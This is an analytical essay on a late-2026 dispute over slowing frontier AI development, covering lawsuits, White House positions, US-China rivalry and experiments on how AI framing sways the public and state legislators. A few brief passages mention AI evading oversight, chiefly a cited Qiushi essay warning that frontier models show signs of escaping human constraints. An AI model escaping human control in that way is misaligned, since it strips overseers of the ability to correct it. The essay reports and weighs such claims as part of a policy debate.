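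The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They argue that even sincere executives could have harmed subscribers, who pay for products that will improve more slowly. In the imaginary example, some of the extra profit from slowing down together might come from those subscribers. The weak point in the plaintiffs' case is whether the companies made an agreement at all. Praising a proposal is different from promising to carry it out, and companies can work together on safety tests without agreeing on how fast each will develop its next model.

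Sacks had written that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". If the companies had made such an agreement, they would have strengthened the suit against them.

On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division for almost the opposite purpose, seeking to halt frontier AI development. They sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

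Both suits could in theory succeed, since one judge could forbid a private agreement to slow down while another ordered every company to stop. As in the states' cases over ChatGPT, the available law shaped how the plaintiffs described the harm. Subscribers can recover money for lost competition, and California lets nonprofits challenge an unfair practice. The suits may also discourage executives from saying that AI is dangerous, which neither group of plaintiffs wants. Such statements now give both groups evidence, so company lawyers have a reason to advise against them.

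### Trump's position and the race with China

Trump's public statements changed several times in ten weeks:

- On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). The same day he described the push for a slowdown as politically motivated.
- On 29 September he and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
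- On 4 October he announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).
- In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Reuters reported this in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).
- On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

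The tone softened, but Trump still wanted to build quickly. On the day of the accord he also backed more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

People who disagreed about the underlying problem were drawn to the accord because they could all accept audits. Sacks had called independent audits a good idea, and Amodei thought the accord encouraged something like his embedded evaluators. A limit on speed would have been much harder to sign, since it makes sense only to those who think the race itself is dangerous.

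Guthrie gave the usual argument against such a limit. White, in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*, quotes him as saying it would be "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit America and expect China to follow. This argument treats Chinese behaviour as fixed, but evidence from November makes that less certain. Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

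An essay does not commit the Chinese government to anything, and a country can fear a technology and still race to build it, as American companies do. China may also suspect that a slowdown is meant to preserve the American lead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second. Amodei's plan faces this objection because he wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that restrict its access to advanced chips. He thinks America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, which may reassure Guthrie but will not appeal to the Chinese government.

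### Three manifestos and what they treat as inevitable

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes three camps in the debate a year before the dispute. It examines their "sociotechnical imaginaries", or shared visions of the future that a technology will bring, using one text to represent each camp. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) represents people who fear extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen represents accelerationists, who want faster progress and little regulation. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholars, who study harms such as surveillance and exploitation.

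| Text | The future it treats as inevitable | What could change or protect that future |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | A superintelligence disempowers or kills everyone | Governments build a global "off switch" and halt development |
| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Markets and technology bring abundance | Entrepreneurs build, and regulators keep out of the way |
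| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) | AI entrenches existing inequality | Communities share control of research and may refuse to build a system |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps are deterministic, because each thinks the future is settled unless people adopt its remedy. Oldenburg and Papyshev think this belief crowds out other policies. They prefer to judge policies by observable results and keep adjusting them.

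"Deterministic" is too strong for some of these positions. MIRI predicts a disaster if companies continue, much as a doctor predicts illness if a patient keeps smoking, and neither claims that people have no choice. Nearly everyone who recommends a policy thinks things will go worse without it. The study's more useful finding is that each camp thinks only one kind of actor can change the outcome. However, the study uses only one text per camp, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they cannot show how these ideas reach policy makers.

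By late 2026, several important positions no longer fit this classification. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes competing voices and ideologies.

- Amodei shares MIRI's fear of self-improving AI and much of Andreessen's hope for abundance. He rejects the idea that disaster has a fixed probability, and thinks careful developers can make the risk very small.
- Sacks sounds like an accelerationist when he calls talk of extinction a hoax. But he also wants audits and liability, and he sided with Lina Khan, who as head of the Federal Trade Commission was known for challenging large technology companies.
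- Public Citizen distrusts companies as the critical scholars do, but seeks something close to MIRI's halt. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders likewise want to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the most advanced development.
- Oldenburg and Papyshev contrasted Chinese policy, with its emphasis on stability and economic modernisation, with Western talk of existential risk. The Qiushi essay makes that contrast less sharp.

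AI companies' own warnings probably helped make the camps less distinct. It is harder for a consumer group to dismiss extinction as science fiction, or for a White House adviser to oppose every safeguard, when the companies selling AI say it could be catastrophic.

### What anyone had done by December

Much of the companies' action came before Amodei's essay. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August and delayed the launch in the week before the essay appeared. By then, it had been in talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. The breach of Hugging Face and OpenAI's own safety threshold explain these steps better than the public argument, which had not yet begun.

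The essay led to one verifiable change: outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic. Governments produced the voluntary accord and a hotline for the United States and China to report incidents. But the companies had not announced any shared limit on speed, and the antitrust waiver was still a proposal. METR's November figures on the length of tasks AI can complete show no slowdown, though ten weeks is a short time to see an effect.

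In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing in general. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts the strategy behind it. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead the industry so that competitors copy its safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz points out that competitors also copy its speed. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", so in his view spreading them doesn't make up for the faster race.

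### Does talk of safety protect the leading companies?

Before this dispute, critics had accused Anthropic of acting in its own interest. When Amodei called in June for mandatory testing, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that he wanted strict rules to lock in the company's dominance. Trent writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) that the word "frontier" works "like a moat".

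The political scientist Dave Karpf makes the charge more carefully. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't.

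Amodei's November proposals address part of this. He wants the law to require evaluators, which could allow penalties to back them. He also opposes weakening companies' existing liability and would let states pass stricter safety laws in most areas. A company that mainly wanted protection would have good reason to ask for the opposite on both liability and state laws. Sacks had accused the companies of seeking immunity as well as an antitrust exemption, but Amodei's position contradicts the accusation about immunity.

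The support of Anthropic's rivals is harder to interpret. Companies behind the leader would be expected to oppose a slowdown that froze the rankings, but they might hope to catch up while the leader waits, and all of them could save money on computing. Self-interest can explain almost any response here, so it is a less informative explanation than critics suppose.

Commercial interest helps explain why Amodei asked for a slowdown that everybody would join and promised that it would not sacrifice commercial advantage. He rejected a pause in 2023, when Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and asked for a slowdown in 2026, when Anthropic was ahead. He attributes the change to more capable models, but Anthropic's competitive position changed over the same period, so his record is not enough to tell how much of the change came from his beliefs and how much from Anthropic's interests.

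A sacrifice that rivals did not match would be better evidence that Anthropic means what it says about pacing. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, while Mowshowitz thinks its record is mixed. The release of Mythos 5 counts against Anthropic, because the company chose the more usable version over one trained to respect boundaries. Anthropic would face a harder test if a future model did badly on alignment tests while OpenAI was about to release a competitor.

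## Whether framing changes what the public and legislators do

In the dispute over slowing AI, people described it as a race, a threat to humanity and a product whose makers should pay for the harm it does, presumably expecting these descriptions to change minds. Researchers can test whether they do by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions. Money, technical progress and politics are then unlikely to explain a difference between the groups.

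### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that talk of existential risk takes attention away from harms AI already causes. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a UK House of Lords warning that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

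Some people argue that warnings of catastrophe increase hype and investment in AI, at the expense of work on current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of this argument. For example, ChatGPT, rather than the warnings, may have attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed may have made people worry about catastrophe.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk makes people worry less about immediate harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

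As intended, the headlines about existential risk strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

| Rating of immediate harms | First result | Result in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
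| How likely are they within ten years? (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| How large would their impact be? (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The drop of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The reported figures for that experiment imply a plausible range for the effect of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a true drop of 0.42 is unlikely.

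This is fairly good evidence that a frightening headline does not make people stop caring about bias. But many critics worry about institutions, which have limited time and money. A survey respondent can rate both loss of control and biased hiring software nine out of ten, while a committee with one free afternoon has to choose between them. The survey also asked people directly about immediate harms, so it could not show whether they would have thought of those harms unprompted.

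*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The available evidence is mixed. In 2023 the British government committed far more money to frontier AI than to reducing bias, though nobody has shown that this money would otherwise have gone to bias. Ethics research kept its share of conference papers while safety research grew.

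Some campaigners assume that fear of extinction crowds out other concerns. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute advises them to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and to add that it isn't conscious. The institute argues that, with "existential fears pushed to the background", people can focus on what they can control. Participants in its focus groups and interviews seemed reassured.

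FrameWorks also ran three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023 (FrameWorks Institute, *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026). Explaining that AI's data come from a biased society helped people understand how AI could harm poor communities and communities of colour. This result supports explaining bias, but it doesn't show that people first had to become less afraid of extinction.

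Advocates who worry about extinction may have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy and communications groups, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action. They report that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health.

### What state legislators clicked on

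Legislators might respond differently from the public, since they hear from lobbyists and can change the law. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes an experiment on all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan think tank to send each legislator one of six emails at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI.

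The emails either told a story or gave expert information with a fact sheet. They dealt with either economic and geopolitical issues, such as competition with China, or social and ethical ones, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. A control group received only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on the story or fact sheet, and who registered for or attended the webinar.

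Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely to engage than the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 10% of the control group had engaged, 13% of those who received a story would have. Expert information worked about as well. Engagement depended on whether the email said anything substantial about AI, and the choice between economic and ethical issues made no clear difference in either party.

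Legislators in well-resourced legislatures also engaged much more, as did those in states that had not yet passed a law on AI.

The experiment therefore found no advantage for either account in getting legislators' attention. It could not show whether the accounts would lead to different laws. A legislator might propose limits on facial recognition after reading about Williams, or research funding after reading about China, but the experiment would record one click in either case.

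The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT, when few legislators had a party line to follow, so the two parties might not respond so similarly now. *How new issues become polarized* combines a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It finds that compromise was common at first, partly because neither party clearly owned the issue. It also lists four things that could make AI partisan, including competing definitions of the problem.

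Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, found that the American public's attention to AI leads policymakers' attention to AI in general, but not their attention to its ethical side. If so, the respondents in Hoes and Gilardi's study could stay worried about bias without Congress spending more time on it.

### Stories about jobs and energy

General attitudes to AI are fairly easy to shift. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found that people who read about AI framed as social progress supported it more than those who read about it framed as a Pandora's box. Newer experiments also measure attitudes to particular policies.

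Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI, automation and jobs from a fictitious politician, or no statement. The optimistic statement promised to promote the technology, the pessimistic one to protect workers from it, and the balanced one to do both. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on the subject.

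| Statement | Change in wanting politicians to intervene | Change in willingness to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 percentage points | −3 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The statements changed people's opinions in the expected direction, but none made them more willing to act. Only about 3% of participants signed a petition, and Battiston and colleagues could not link those signatures to the statements people had read.

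The pattern was less clear for particular policies. All three statements slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts, so their content hardly mattered for those policies. Content mattered more for taxing robots, which was more popular after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. Support for innovation tax credits rose by 3 to 4 points after the optimistic and balanced statements.

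About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on policy preferences. By then, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed. A real campaign would also repeat its message for months, so the follow-up is better evidence about a single speech than about years of advocacy.

Framing can change beliefs much more than it changes support for a policy. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave each of 2,142 Americans a text presenting AI as good for the environment, a text presenting it as bad, or no text. On scales from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's opinion of AI's environmental impact by 29 points but raised support for regulating AI companies by only 5. The positive text raised their opinion by 21 points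 and lowered support for regulation by a statistically insignificant 4.

The exception was a subsidy for heating and cooling systems that use AI. The positive text, which was about saving energy in buildings, raised support for it by 15 points. The subsidy had the same purpose, so a frame may have more effect on policy when it comes close to describing the remedy. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made almost no difference.

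Calling AI a dangerous consumer product, as the states suing OpenAI do, might have mixed effects. FrameWorks found that people who think of AI as a consumer good tend to ask who can afford it. Many also see it as an objective tool and blame bad outcomes on whoever used it, which makes them underestimate the need to regulate the industry. But these findings describe how people already think, not how they would respond to a warning about an unsafe chatbot.

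### Calling AI a race

American politicians often use competition with China as an argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

In an experiment for GovAI's 2019 report *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers randomly assigned Americans to read an argument for staying ahead of China in AI, a warning that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, a similar warning that appealed to common humanity, or nothing further. Most messages barely changed support for military AI or for cooperation with China, but the warning without the appeal to common humanity reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%.

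However, the researchers had told everyone, including the control group, that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore compared opinions about what to do in a race, and could not show how people respond when they first hear that they are in one. Participants also saw little conflict between the policies, and 29% of those who supported cooperation also wanted more military investment.

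Many Americans think U.S. leadership in AI is important before any researcher contacts them, so another mention of China may not add much. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of respondents rated its importance at least six out of ten.

Recent polls appear to show larger effects, but they are harder to interpret. Gallup found that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons, and 53% did if other countries built them first. That condition changes the situation as well as the framing, because a person can reasonably want a weapon only if an enemy has it. America's New Majority Project, a partisan pollster, reports that support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33% after people considered a Chinese lead. It asked the same people twice, and some may have changed their answer because they guessed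 what the pollster wanted.

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* got nearly the opposite result in 2026. Asked to weigh rules against the American lead, most voters chose rules. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* tested eight wordings on federal oversight in June 2026, and support ranged from 59%, for a version about national-security testing, to 78%. The institute campaigns for AI safety, but its results suggest that wording can change the size of the majority more easily than it can change which side has the majority.

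A race can also affect behaviour through its incentives. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind that paid more at first. Fear of falling behind was one reason people chose the unsafe option. Every pair played a race, so the study did not test the effect of the word "race", but it suggests that companies under competitive pressure might take unsafe shortcuts whatever anyone calls the situation.

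### Who supplied the frames in the Senate

Researchers choose which frames people see in an experiment, but in politics someone has to introduce a frame to legislators. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined how this happened in six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped the witnesses' and senators' statements by theme.

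Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses and senators shared, each of which made some kinds of governance look unworkable or undesirable.

| Shared idea | Example | What it counted against |
|---|---|---|
| AI will bring enormous benefits | Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more | Giving much weight to present harms |
| AI is inevitable | Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen" | Slowing development or limiting its spread |
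| American AI serves American values | Rijul Gupta, who runs the company Deep Media, warned against China's "state-driven approach" | Strong state control |

Christina Montgomery of IBM proposed "precision regulation", which would set rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. This resembles the EU's approach to hiring tools, but it would rule out proposals like California's vetoed bill SB 1047, which would have covered the largest models regardless of their use.

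Leach also shows that no witness represented a trade union, although the senators were discussing a technology that might replace workers. An experiment would not reveal this absence, because its participants respond only to the messages a researcher has prepared. It also would not show which proposals senators dismissed before anyone had drafted a bill.

The evidence that senators got these ideas from industry is weaker. Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, but only eight of the 21 witnesses in the study's list are categorized purely as industry. Another five had a past or present connection to the industry. Russell, who gave the most extravagant estimate of AI's benefits, had also signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause.

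The order of events matters too. Leach quotes William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA saying that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker could not have taken it from Dally's testimony. Another pair of quotations fits Leach's account better. Sam Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, though current systems could not. At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the caveat.

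Even this sequence can't establish a cause, since Blumenthal could have read the same claims in a newspaper. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the race with China in advertisements, white papers and hearings. This repetition may well influence senators, but it makes the effect of any one hearing harder to isolate.

The hearings also made the idea that nobody could slow AI seem more durable than it was. Amodei, who testified at the second hearing, was asking for a slowdown three years later.

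A short survey experiment can isolate the effect of a message, but it can't reproduce years of lobbying. Schiff and Schiff randomly assigned legislators to get an email about a wrongful arrest or one about China, so researchers could check whether the two groups later sponsored different AI bills. However, one email from 2021 probably had too small an effect to detect. A better test would be to brief legislators' staff regularly and choose at random which account of the problem they hear.
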